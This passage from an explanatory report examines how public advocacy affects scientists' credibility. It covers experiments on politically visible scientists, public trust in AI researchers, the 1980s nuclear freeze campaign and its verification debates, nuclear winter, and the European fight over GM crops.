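The disagreement may come from how the scientists were presented. Dr Fraser appeared in a news story as a scientist who had taken one action, while the profiles presented activism as part of the scientists' identity. A reader can admire someone for going on a march and still be wary of a researcher who introduces herself as an activist.

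Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on climate scientists. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, they found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or weakens credibility, and the effects they did find, in either direction, were modest. Four of the review's six authors, Sachisthal, Cologna, Dablander and van Eck, also worked on studies described above.

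### Party loyalties

Scientists lose considerably more credibility when they show support for a political party. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) examined what 97,737 American academics posted on Twitter between 2016 and 2022. They found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

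They then wrote profiles of invented academics, using political posts based on real tweets, and had a representative sample of 1,700 Americans rate the profiles. A second sample of 2,000 gave the same main results. The table compares each kind of scientist with one who showed no political leaning.

| Scientist's visible politics | Credibility | Readers' willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
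|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

These averages combine groups that responded differently. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about the same and trusted Republican ones less. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. Strongly conservative posts put some Republicans off, though less than Democratic posts did. Most of the penalty therefore comes from people on the other political side.

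Alabrese and colleagues also tested 135 journalists, who decide which experts the public hears from. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to put their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The figures for Democratic scientists were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. They were probably this small because so many of the journalists were liberal.

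Dr Wilson did much better than these academics, most likely because his readers rated all six of his posts as more scientific than political. He recommended policies but made no overtly partisan statement. The academics' profiles showed which side they took in national politics, and this affected their ratings more than their seniority, gender, field or university did. The design may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because a political post stands out in a short profile with little else in it.

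Policy and party are still hard to separate completely. In a further test, Alabrese and colleagues varied whether economists tweeted about politically charged research and whether they also signalled a party leaning. Republicans found economists less credible for sharing research that clashed with their views, even without a party signal, and a left-leaning signal made this worse. Democrats found economists more credible for sharing research that matched their views, unless the economists also signalled a right leaning. So an expert can lose credibility with some of her audience by sharing research on a contested subject, even if she recommends nothing.

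The compulsory flu jab probably belongs in the same category. Dr Wilson lost 0.38 points, about 7% of his average rating, which is close to what moderately partisan academics lost. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different scales.

Scientists themselves think expertise matters. The 128 whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed expected scientists to gain slightly from sharing opinions within their own field and to lose slightly from going outside it. They also overestimated how much political posts would damage credibility. None of these experiments isolated the effect of expertise, and the indirect evidence that it matters is weak. Dr Wilson lost credibility when he recommended compulsory vaccination, even though Beall and colleagues had introduced him as an internationally recognised expert on public health. A climate scientist has no more authority on coal-fired plants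 than on nuclear ones, but only the nuclear recommendation hurt his credibility. The Dutch professor gained slightly in credibility after suggesting financial aid for people who wanted greener gardens, which van Sebille and colleagues admit was outside his field.

Staying within one's field is still sensible, since experts are more likely to be wrong outside it. But it doesn't seem to protect their credibility when people dislike the recommendation.

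### AI researchers

None of these experiments tested an AI researcher, and there seems to be no published experiment in which one warns of danger or calls for regulation. The claim that the AI company staff who spoke out in 2026 would fare as climate scientists do is therefore an inference. Participants also encountered an unknown scientist only once, so the experiments are weak evidence about somebody as famous as Carl Sagan, who spent years campaigning on nuclear winter.

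AI researchers who campaign would start with less public trust than scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that in February 2025 Americans rated AI scientists' trustworthiness at 2.97 out of 5, against 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap in perceived competence was smaller (3.65 against 3.91). AI scientists' lowest score, 2.33, was on the question about unintended consequences.

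Low trust in the field might even help those who warn about it. Beall and colleagues note that people tend to trust speakers more when they seem to argue against their own interests, and a researcher who asks the government to regulate her own industry appears to be doing that. But she could also be accused of hypocrisy. Van Sebille and colleagues cite research by Attari and others in which scientists with a large carbon footprint lost credibility, and readers became less willing to support the policies those scientists recommended. A researcher who warns of extinction while paid by a company that builds the models could face the same complaint, though one who has resigned could answer it more easily.

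AI researchers' biggest advantage is that AI has not yet divided the parties much. Liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in how they saw AI scientists in 2025, compared with 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and also found that AI was not a polarised issue, although Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

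Both surveys predate the public campaigning of 2026. If one party adopts AI regulation as its cause, a researcher who recommends outside audits could begin to look partisan even if her recommendation stayed the same. She would be in much the same position as the economists whose research annoyed Republicans, and could do little beyond keeping her distance from candidates and working visibly with legislators from both parties.

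## Did the nuclear freeze campaign help the arms control experts?

The experiments on scientists who campaign mostly measured reactions to a page or two of text. The American nuclear freeze campaign lasted for most of the 1980s, and the president opposed it. It is a good test of the question because its founder, Randall Forsberg, was a specialist who gave a technical proposal to people with no training in the subject.

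### A proposal short enough for a town meeting

In 1979 the main American peace groups were asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them in December that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop as well. She then drafted the four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which three of the groups and her own institute published in April 1980. It proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying warheads, missiles and aircraft under an agreement that each side could verify, and make cuts later.

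Forsberg explained the details of the freeze in *Scientific American* in November 1982, and *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter in the National Academies' 1985 survey of arms control, summarizes them. Both sides would stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons and stop assembling new warheads. Each side could repair its missiles or replace them with the same model, and could replace its submarines one for one if the new ones carried existing missiles. Most voters never saw these details. As the National Academies note, no authoritative text of the proposal existed, so voters and senators could support "the freeze" and mean different things by it.

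Support for a freeze spread faster than the campaign's leaders had planned. Activists in western Massachusetts put it on the ballot in November 1980, to the leaders' dismay, and won in 59 of 62 towns. According to Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study based on White House files, it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day. The campaign put its headquarters in St Louis, away from the East Coast peace groups, to show that it was mainstream. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. In June nearly a million people marched in New York, and the campaign delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures. That autumn ten states voted on a freeze, and only Arizona rejected it.

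Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour of a freeze and 20% against, almost the same as six polls the year before. Support was broad but not very deep. In a *Newsweek* poll in the spring of 1982, 60% favoured a freeze and 43% had not heard of the campaign, so some supporters had apparently first heard of the idea from the pollster. In California, where both sides advertised and the film star Charlton Heston appeared for the opponents, the freeze measure passed by only 52% to 48%.

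Congress was harder to persuade. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 for a substitute resolution, backed by Reagan, that postponed a freeze until both sides had made deep cuts. In May 1983 it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but opponents had added so many amendments that they claimed victory too. One amendment would end the freeze if reductions didn't follow within a set time. The resolution was not binding, and Maar notes that a week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate set the freeze aside in October by 58 to 40.

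The campaign then asked Congress for a legally binding measure that would withhold money for warhead tests and new missiles for as long as the Soviet Union also held back. According to the National Academies, the campaign lost supporters in Congress as a result, because members could no longer vote for both the freeze and the MX missile. Public attention and support had got a nonbinding version of the proposal through one chamber.

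### What the specialists thought

Reagan's first objection was that the Soviet Union was ahead, so a freeze would make its lead permanent. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) found that each side led in some ways. The United States had more warheads and more accurate long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had more launchers, heavier payloads and a newer force, and the difference in age would matter more as both arsenals got older. People who thought the two sides were roughly equal wanted an immediate freeze, while those who thought the Soviets were ahead wanted cuts before a freeze.

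Some specialists who rejected Reagan's view of the nuclear balance had a better objection to the freeze. It would stop the Americans replacing vulnerable land-based missiles or ageing bombers, but leave the Soviets free to improve their air defences and their ability to hunt submarines. Supporters replied that no foreseeable improvement would prevent the United States from retaliating. In 1983 the House tried to meet the objection by including some of these defences in its freeze resolution, but critics pointed out that this would make the agreement even harder to negotiate and verify.

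Verification caused the most trouble. Earlier treaties had limited launchers largely because satellites can count them. Lowenthal and Freedman judged that a halt to deployment would be the easiest part of a freeze to monitor, and that full missile tests were also easy to see. Production was difficult to monitor because it happens inside buildings. Forsberg's side argued that a complete ban would be easier to check than a partial one, since any activity would be a violation and there would be no quotas to argue about.

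In September 1982 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, held two days of hearings in a Senate office building. Its director, Jeremy Stone, opened them by saying that public interest in a freeze obliged specialists to give the idea far more attention than they had so far. Excerpts in the federation's *To What Extent Can the Arms Race Be Frozen?* (1982) show specialists examining the idea in detail.

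Carl Duckett, who had run the CIA's science and technology directorate, asked Forsberg what she meant by "production". She said it covered making weapons material, fabricating nuclear parts and final assembly. He answered that nobody he knew of had a clear idea how much material each side already held, so a ban had no firm starting point. He also worried about "breakout", in which one side perfects a guidance system in its space programme and then quickly fits it to missiles. He was more hopeful about flight tests, and very confident that American monitoring would catch significant changes in missiles over a five-year freeze. Forsberg had always intended the freeze to last only five or ten years, to allow time to negotiate reductions.

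Paul Warnke, formerly the chief American negotiator in the SALT talks on strategic arms, told the panel that he completely supported a freeze. But he thought a production ban would require factory inspections under procedures nobody had yet worked out, and he would not fully endorse the claim that a more comprehensive treaty is easier to verify.

Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had advised the government on weapons for years, said a comprehensive freeze was not yet feasible "because we have not done the studies". He estimated that the studies would take two years and thought independent organisations could do them jointly with Soviet counterparts. Frank von Hippel, the physicist who chaired the Federation, asked whether the two governments could begin with agreements that were already complete or nearly so, such as the SALT II treaty on launchers and the draft ban on nuclear tests. Garwin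 said they could finish those in a couple of months, but only if there was political pressure to do so.

The campaign supplied that pressure, and some supporters of SALT endorsed the freeze for that reason even though they doubted that anyone could negotiate one. Others feared that it would crowd out SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in 1979 but the Senate had never approved. There was very little to crowd out, because President Carter had asked the Senate to suspend work on the treaty in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Reagan's administration never asked it to resume. The freeze resolution that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in June 1982 also called for prompt approval of SALT II.

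### The White House and the KGB

Reagan's staff took the campaign seriously from early 1982. Maar quotes an April memo in which William Clark, the national security adviser, suggested that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another aide warned against deriding people who held the idea so closely, and a third wanted to adopt the word "freeze" to win over part of the movement. In May David Gergen, the communications director, reported that he and Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane, would chair an "anti-freeze" group. McFarlane later described to Wittner a group, presumably the same one, with members from the CIA, the State and Defense Departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He told them to travel the country and speak against the freeze.

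Reagan went further at a press conference on 11 November 1982. Asked whether he had evidence of foreign involvement in the peace movement, he said that most of its members were sincere, but that there was "no question about foreign agents that were sent to help instigate" it and help create it, according to the transcript in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). He had relied heavily on two articles in *Reader's Digest*. One was probably by the magazine's senior editor John Barron, since his *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* made much the same case, that Soviet sympathisers had manipulated a movement full of patriotic, sensible people.

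The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* prints Forsberg's reply. The magazine had hinted that the campaign took its cue from a speech the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave in early 1981, but she had published the "Call" in April 1980. Two Soviet citizens did attend the campaign's first national conference, where they had been invited to explain publicly how Moscow might respond. They were unenthusiastic and urged the Americans to ratify SALT II. A campaigner who had gone to a meeting of the pro-Soviet US Peace Council stayed for two hours, to make sure his organisation was not involved.

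The House Intelligence Committee had already taken evidence from the FBI and the CIA in July. Its chairman, Edward Boland, said the hearings gave "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage or manipulate" the movement. In March 1983 a congressman released the FBI's report, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Young Releases FBI Report* (1983). The FBI did not believe that the Soviets had achieved a dominant role in the movement or controlled it.

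The same report describes a real Soviet effort. KGB officers had tried to recruit sources among activists. The US Peace Council, run by American Communists, had at least one seat on the committee that organised the New York march, and pressed the committee to blame only the United States. The committee compromised on an official call that addressed all nuclear governments but was aimed mainly at Washington. The FBI admitted it could hardly tell how much difference such efforts made, and did not believe they explained the size of the crowd.

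The administration's defenders had some evidence, but neither the hearings nor the FBI report supports Reagan's claim that foreign agents helped to create the movement. A National Security Council official nonetheless described the claim as "careful and limited" in a January 1983 memo in a second folder, the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1983).

The accusation did little visible damage. Reagan had made a milder version of it in early October 1982, a month before the freeze won in eight of the nine states that voted on it. Average support in the polls was the same in 1983 as in 1982, and the House passed its resolution some six weeks after the FBI report. But these results measure support, and they don't show whether officials or voters trusted the freeze's authors less. The accusation was also easier to refute because Forsberg had dated documents and an investigating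 agency outside the movement largely agreed with her.

The most damaging reply to the freeze may have been the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles that critics called Star Wars. Reagan announced it in March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze resolution. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him the previous July as a "uniquely effective reply" to the freeze's advocates. Maar thinks the initiative took the campaign's momentum by offering frightened people another way to escape the nuclear threat. It also gave the arms control experts a new problem, because they regarded the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as the foundation for any limits on offensive weapons. The campaign was not solely responsible for the initiative, since Reagan had already wanted a way to abolish nuclear weapons.

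### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Negotiators knew the proposed test ban better than any other part of the freeze. A 1963 treaty had already banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Governments left out underground tests partly because American opponents of a complete ban claimed that the Soviets could make an explosion's seismic signal up to 300 times smaller by testing in a huge, deep cavern. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) call that figure exaggerated in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. The Soviets feared that American inspectors would be spies. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration still held that nobody could verify a complete ban.

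The three men helped answer this objection themselves. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests and invited the Americans to do the same, but Reagan declined. That autumn Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, funded by people and organisations worried about the nuclear threat. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences run seismic stations together around both countries' test sites. Velikhov obtained his government's approval over a weekend. Garwin had suggested this kind of joint study between independent organisations in 1982.

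The method relied on explosions and earthquakes looking different at different frequencies. On 14 September 1979, seismometers in Norway picked up a distant earthquake and, about a minute later, a small nuclear test in Kazakhstan equal to 500 tons of TNT. Between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, the range seismologists normally use, the earthquake hid the test. Between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, the test stood out as a tall, narrow spike. The American team therefore brought instruments that recorded higher frequencies and put them in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The scientists also set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the rock carried the signal, because the same bomb makes a weaker trace in rock that absorbs more energy.

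The first Americans arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began to set up three stations. In August the House passed a measure that would have stopped American tests above one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Edward Markey, who had introduced the freeze resolution in the House in 1982, worked on the August measure with a congressional aide who had been at the Moscow workshop.

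Von Hippel and colleagues credit the vote to the Soviet display of openness. The representatives cannot have been voting on the seismologists' findings, because the team had been in the Soviet Union for only a few weeks. Sceptics had doubted both that instruments could detect a small test and that Moscow would let foreigners install them. The scientists had answered the second doubt by arriving.

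It took six more years to win enough votes in the Senate. The law that President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992 halted American tests and required the government to negotiate a complete ban, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. The treaty has still not entered into force, because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. But von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998. They find the evidence for recent American accusations against China ambiguous, and the Trump administrations have offered no evidence for their accusations against Russia.

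The test ban is the clearest example of the freeze movement influencing law, but lay people did only part of the work. They made members of Congress take a position on arms control, and some of those members were still in office when the scientists gave them something specific to vote for. Specialists designed the monitoring stations and found the partners, and without Gorbachev's moratorium there would have been no Soviet offer to check.

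### Nuclear winter

Scientists took a different risk with nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the earth. The astronomer Carl Sagan described it to millions of readers of the Sunday magazine *Parade* on 30 October 1983, almost eight weeks before *Science* published the research paper by Richard Turco, Sagan and three colleagues. Other scientists had reviewed the work at a private meeting that spring, but most specialists first heard of it from the press. Sagan also used the theory to argue that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter.

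The calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or seasons, and found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C after a large war. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that a three-dimensional model that included the oceans showed much milder cooling, more like autumn than winter. They still expected it to threaten harvests and so cause famine. Conservative critics treated the revision as proof that the original had been propaganda. Sagan's public standing suffered again in 1991, when smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells did not disrupt the climate across Asia as he had warned it might.

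In some later climate models, smoke stays aloft for years, so the basic concern about nuclear winter has outlasted the original estimates. The research also seems to have influenced Gorbachev, who said in a 2000 interview that it had been a great stimulus to him to act. The scientists lost credibility with some of their peers but gained influence with a head of government, who did not need a precise estimate of the cooling.

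The freeze was less vulnerable to this kind of setback. Forsberg was making a request of governments, which critics could call unwise or unverifiable but no new model could show to be false. Sagan had publicised specific temperature forecasts, and people remembered them when they changed. The seismic project also drew publicity before it had results, but its organisers had promised only to install the instruments that would produce them.

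### Who deserves credit for the treaties?

In 1987 the superpowers agreed to scrap their intermediate-range land-based missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range forces. Wittner argues that the freeze movement and its allies abroad brought about these agreements. His best evidence is that in April 1982, weeks after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Gergen recalled that colleagues had seen the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Wittner takes that remark from Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), which argues that protest pushed the administration into strategic arms talks.

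The dates fit Knopf's claim. Lowenthal and Freedman wrote that the administration had been slow to produce an arms control proposal and that freeze supporters moved to fill the gap. Reagan announced his plan for large cuts in May 1982, and the talks opened in June. The Federation of American Scientists (1983) attributed the administration's new interest in arms control to the freeze's poll numbers, but thought much of it was cosmetic. However, the talks produced no treaty for nine years.

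The movement's influence on the treaties is harder to establish. Reagan won re-election in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, and by the time of the first treaty the campaign had merged with another group. Some historians, including Paul Lettow, present Reagan as a sincere abolitionist who needed no push from protesters. Others credit his arms buildup, arguing that the Soviets would bargain only with a rival that was getting stronger. But Warnke had told the 1982 hearing that, in his experience, the ability to build a weapon gave a negotiator more leverage than the finished weapon did.

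Von Hippel and colleagues give Gorbachev the main credit, although they had reason to favour their own side. Wittner replies that the movement had converted Gorbachev himself, and quotes him as saying that his "new thinking" took in the conclusions of scientists, doctors and antiwar organisations. This is evidence that outsiders influenced him, but not that American voters did. Velikhov had travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984, before Gorbachev took power, and became a close adviser. Gorbachev could therefore hear the experts' case even if he knew nothing of the freeze votes in Vermont.

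Wittner also overstates what the freeze achieved when he writes that both countries had stopped developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. In 1990, the US Navy began to deploy the Trident II, one of the missiles that Forsberg's plan would have banned. The United States did stop making plutonium for weapons, but von Hippel and colleagues explain that it closed the reactors because of safety fears after the Chernobyl accident.

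The campaign probably hastened the talks and certainly changed how Reagan spoke about nuclear war. The specialists who took part do not seem to have lost their standing with officials. Reagan accused the movement Forsberg led of serving Soviet interests, but the administration of his Republican successor, George H. W. Bush, asked her to advise it on nuclear policy.

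## What became of expert proposals on GM crops once the public was alarmed?

Forsberg wrote the freeze campaign's demand, but the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops had no such author. A GM crop carries a gene that scientists have inserted in a laboratory, often from another species. Most specialists wanted regulators to check each new plant and let farmers grow the safe ones, while most campaigners wanted to keep all GM crops out. The campaigners got much of what they wanted in about three years, which is why people planning protests against AI have studied the case.

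### What the specialists wanted

In 1986 an expert group convened by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended that governments assess each modified organism separately (case by case). Developers would move it from the laboratory to a small plot and then to open fields only as the results at each stage allowed (step by step). The risk of genetic modification depends on what is made with it. A maize plant that produces its own insecticide raises questions about insects that a slow-ripening tomato does not. The European Union wrote case-by-case assessment into a directive in 1990.

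Allergen testing was part of that procedure. An inserted gene usually makes the plant produce a new protein, and most food allergens are proteins. Specialists wanted developers to compare the new protein with known allergens and to check whether heat and digestion destroy it, since many allergens survive both. If the gene came from a food that causes allergies, they also wanted the protein tested with blood from people who have that allergy. In the mid-1990s the American seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve animal feed. Blood serum from eight of nine people allergic to Brazil nuts reacted to the new protein, and the company abandoned the beans.

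Many GM crops make a toxin from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. Refuges were meant to stop insects becoming resistant to it. A refuge is an area of ordinary crop near the Bt crop, where non-resistant insects can survive. Suppose one in a thousand copies of an insect gene confers resistance, and an insect needs two such copies to survive the toxin. About one insect in a million has both. If ten million larvae hatch and a fifth of the land is refuge, about eight resistant insects survive in the Bt fields and two million ordinary ones survive in the refuge. Nearly every resistant insect then mates with an ordinary one, and their young inherit only one copy and die on the Bt crop. Without a refuge, the resistant survivors can mate only with each other, and all their young are resistant.

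Specialists also wanted field monitoring to continue after approval, because a small trial can't show what happens to wildlife when farmers change how they weed a whole region.

### Europe turns against GM food

*Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003), a study centred on France, reports that few people outside a small circle discussed GM crops until late 1996. Then the first GM imports arrived from the United States, and the European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Novartis over the objections of most member governments.

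Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, measured the change in public opinion with surveys carried out for the European Commission in 1996 and 1999. He counted people as opponents if they thought GM food useless, risky, morally unacceptable and not worth encouraging. The share of opponents rose from 39% to 53% across the EU, from 46% to 65% in France, and from 33% to just over half in Britain, where published figures range from 51% to 53%.

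Those percentages leave out about half the sample, who had no settled view. Among all respondents, supporters fell from 32% to 21%, while opponents rose only from 20% to 24%. The main change was therefore that people stopped supporting GM food, many of them without becoming firm opponents.

Campaigners did a lot to bring this about. Bonny describes how Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and organic farming groups in France gained allies such as the farmers' union Confédération Paysanne. They used petitions, lawsuits, demonstrations and standard letters to politicians and food companies. They were also early users of mailing lists and websites, and Bonny argues that partial or biased information came to look reliable there because people repeated it so often. She also credits the GM campaign with helping to rescue Greenpeace France from serious financial trouble.

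Retailers then made the alarm look justified. Gaskell reports that a small British supermarket chain, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced it would stop using GM ingredients. Its rivals followed, mostly to protect their market share. People in his focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that they had been eating something unsafe for years without being told.

Austria and Luxembourg banned the Novartis maize in early 1997, within weeks of its approval. In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared they would block all new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, enough to block an approval, which needed 62. The Commission could still have approved crops on its own authority when the ministers failed to decide, as it had done with the Novartis maize,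 but it no longer dared to. The EU approved no new GM crop or food under the directive between October 1998 and May 2004.

### Why mad cow disease mattered

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a human form of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, from beef. Ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. BSE is a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other cattle. It has nothing to do with genetic engineering, but the first GM imports arrived a few months after the admission.

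Shoppers can't test food, so they rely on officials and scientists to vouch for it. After BSE, people had good reason to doubt the same institutions when they vouched for GM maize. France had also had scandals over asbestos and HIV-infected blood. Bonny argues that these affairs led people to believe that companies and public authorities sometimes disregard health risks to protect economic or political interests. More evidence about genes would not have restored people's belief in the institutions' honesty and goodwill. Gaskell found similar doubts about governments that promoted biotechnology while regulating it, and about scientists who seemed to have become businessmen.

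The crops also offered shoppers no benefit to offset the risk. Gaskell found that Europeans supported genetic engineering for medicines because they could see the benefit, even though many thought it risky. They were roughly neutral about GM crops and opposed GM food. He concluded that most people cared about food safety and choice, and less about the environmental harm that some activist groups stressed. Refuges and wildlife monitoring therefore addressed risks that few shoppers were worried about.

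The distrust lasted for years. In 2001, 70.9% of Europeans told the European Commission's pollsters they did not want GM food, and 95% wanted the right to choose. FoodNavigator's *Europeans still largely oppose GMOs, says new report* (2006) reported 58% opposition in a survey of 25,000 people, though the pollsters had asked a different question.

### What the new law kept and added

In March 2001 the EU replaced its old directive with Directive 2001/18, which on paper was a gain for the specialists. The new law kept case-by-case and step-by-step assessment, and added a requirement that every company submit a plan for monitoring its crop after approval.

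The directive also met several demands from consumers and campaigners. It committed regulators to the precautionary principle, which lets them act against a serious risk before it is proven. It required labels, public consultation and public registers of where GM crops grow, and it limited each approval to ten years. Regulations in 2003 extended the labels to foods such as refined oil, which may contain no detectable trace of the new gene. Such labels show shoppers how the food was made, which many wanted to know, but have little to do with risk.

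The directive did not make the scientific assessment decisive. The European Food Safety Authority, set up in 2002, assesses each application and has usually judged the crop as safe as its ordinary equivalent. Member governments then vote, but they have almost never reached the required majority for or against approval. The Commission has then approved many GM products for import, mostly as animal feed, but very few for planting. In 2018 European farmers grew about 120,000 hectares of GM maize, nearly all in Spain, while Americans grew about 75 million hectares of GM crops.

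### Pusztai's potatoes and Séralini's rats

Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television in August 1998 that rats fed GM potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems. The potatoes contained a snowdrop gene for a protein that harms insects. He had gone to the public before publishing his results, as Sagan had with nuclear winter. His institute suspended him within days. In 1999 reviewers for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found that he had tested too few rats and that their diets differed by more than the inserted gene, so nobody could tell what had caused the changes. *The Lancet* published some of the data that October, with six rats on each diet.

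By then the correction made little difference to the campaign. In February 1999 about twenty scientists had publicly defended Pusztai, newspapers had taken up the story, and large supermarkets were removing GM ingredients.

English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, had a better argument. It worried that if crops were engineered to survive weedkiller, farmers would spray whole fields and leave fewer weeds and seeds for insects and birds. In 1998 it asked for a delay, and the government and the industry agreed to hold back commercial planting while researchers tested the idea. For each crop, the researchers used about 60 fields, sowing half of each field with the GM variety and half with an ordinary one. In 2003 they reported fewer weeds and seeds in GM beet and spring oilseed rape than in the ordinary varieties, but more in GM maize. Specialists had asked for this kind of careful,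 crop-by-crop evidence.

Public alarm probably helped bring about those trials, since a company facing a hostile public had more reason to accept a delay. But activists also damaged the trials. In July 1999 Greenpeace volunteers cut down a trial crop of GM maize in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. It is hard to show that Pusztai's claim hurt English Nature's credibility with officials, who ran the trials anyway. But the wildlife question had to compete for the public's attention with a story about poisoned rats.

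Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French molecular biologist, made a more dramatic claim in September 2012. His team had fed 200 rats for two years on combinations of a GM maize and Roundup, the weedkiller it tolerates, and reported more tumours and earlier deaths. Photographs of rats with huge tumours were seen around the world. But each group had only ten rats, and each sex had only one untreated group to compare with nine treated ones. The rats also came from a strain that often develops tumours in old age. If each rat had an even chance of a tumour, a group of ten could easily have anywhere from two to eight rats with tumours by chance. An untreated group that happened to have few would make the treated groups look harmed.

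The journal retracted Séralini's paper in November 2013. Its editor found no fraud but judged the results inconclusive. Another journal republished the paper in 2014. Kenya had banned GM imports in November 2012, citing the study among its reasons, and kept the ban for almost ten years.

Séralini also had a reasonable complaint, that companies ran their own safety tests, usually for 90 days at most, and kept much of the data confidential. His experiment made that complaint easy to dismiss, but it did lead to more testing. In 2013 the Commission made a 90-day rat feeding study compulsory for nearly every new GM food application, although the Food Safety Authority's scientists had advised requiring one only when earlier tests gave a reason for concern. The rule used many more animals than case-by-case testing would have. European and French public funds then paid for longer feeding studies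 with larger groups, which found no harm from the maize.

### StarLink

American campaigners did better in 2000, when they relied on a test that anyone could repeat. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved StarLink, a Bt maize made by Aventis, only for animal feed and industrial use, because its toxin resisted heat and digestion longer than other Bt toxins and so might be an allergen. The allergen assessment had worked as specialists intended, but the restriction depended on farmers and grain merchants keeping StarLink apart from other maize, and nobody was checking supermarket food for it.

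A coalition that included Friends of the Earth bought taco shells and other maize products and sent them to a commercial laboratory, which found StarLink DNA in the taco shells. The *Washington Post* reported the result on 18 September 2000. Kraft, which sold the shells, confirmed the finding and recalled them within days. Companies eventually recalled about 300 products, although farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1% of American maize land.

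The campaigners were right that StarLink maize was in the food supply, but they had not shown that it made anybody ill. Government scientists tested blood from 17 people who reported allergic reactions after eating maize products and found no antibodies to the StarLink protein, though the EPA's advisers did not think the test was sensitive enough to rule out an allergy. Aventis gave up its registration, and the EPA said it would no longer approve crops for animal feed unless it also approved them for people. That decision strengthened the experts' allergen rule. The campaigners had done some of the field monitoring that the regulators lacked.

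### What strong opponents know

Pusztai and Séralini were scientists, and lay campaigners had to decide whether to believe them. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) studied how well ordinary opponents understand the science. They asked 501 Americans from a nationally representative sample how strongly they opposed GM food and how concerned they were about it, and averaged the two answers on a seven-point scale. Participants then rated their own understanding of GM food out of seven and marked 15 statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", true or false, for a score between −45 and 45.

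Each extra point of opposition was associated with 1.35 fewer points on the quiz and 0.26 more points of self-rated understanding, so the strongest opponents scored about eight points lower than people with no opposition but rated their understanding about one and a half points higher. A further study of 537 people reversed the order of the questions and found almost the same result, so strong opponents were not merely claiming knowledge to justify an opinion they had just given.

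The European evidence is weaker. In samples of 500 people in France and 519 in Germany, strong opponents again thought they knew more, but they did not score significantly lower. Fernbach and colleagues then found the negative link in 20 of 25 countries in a 2005 European survey. In France and Germany it accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores.

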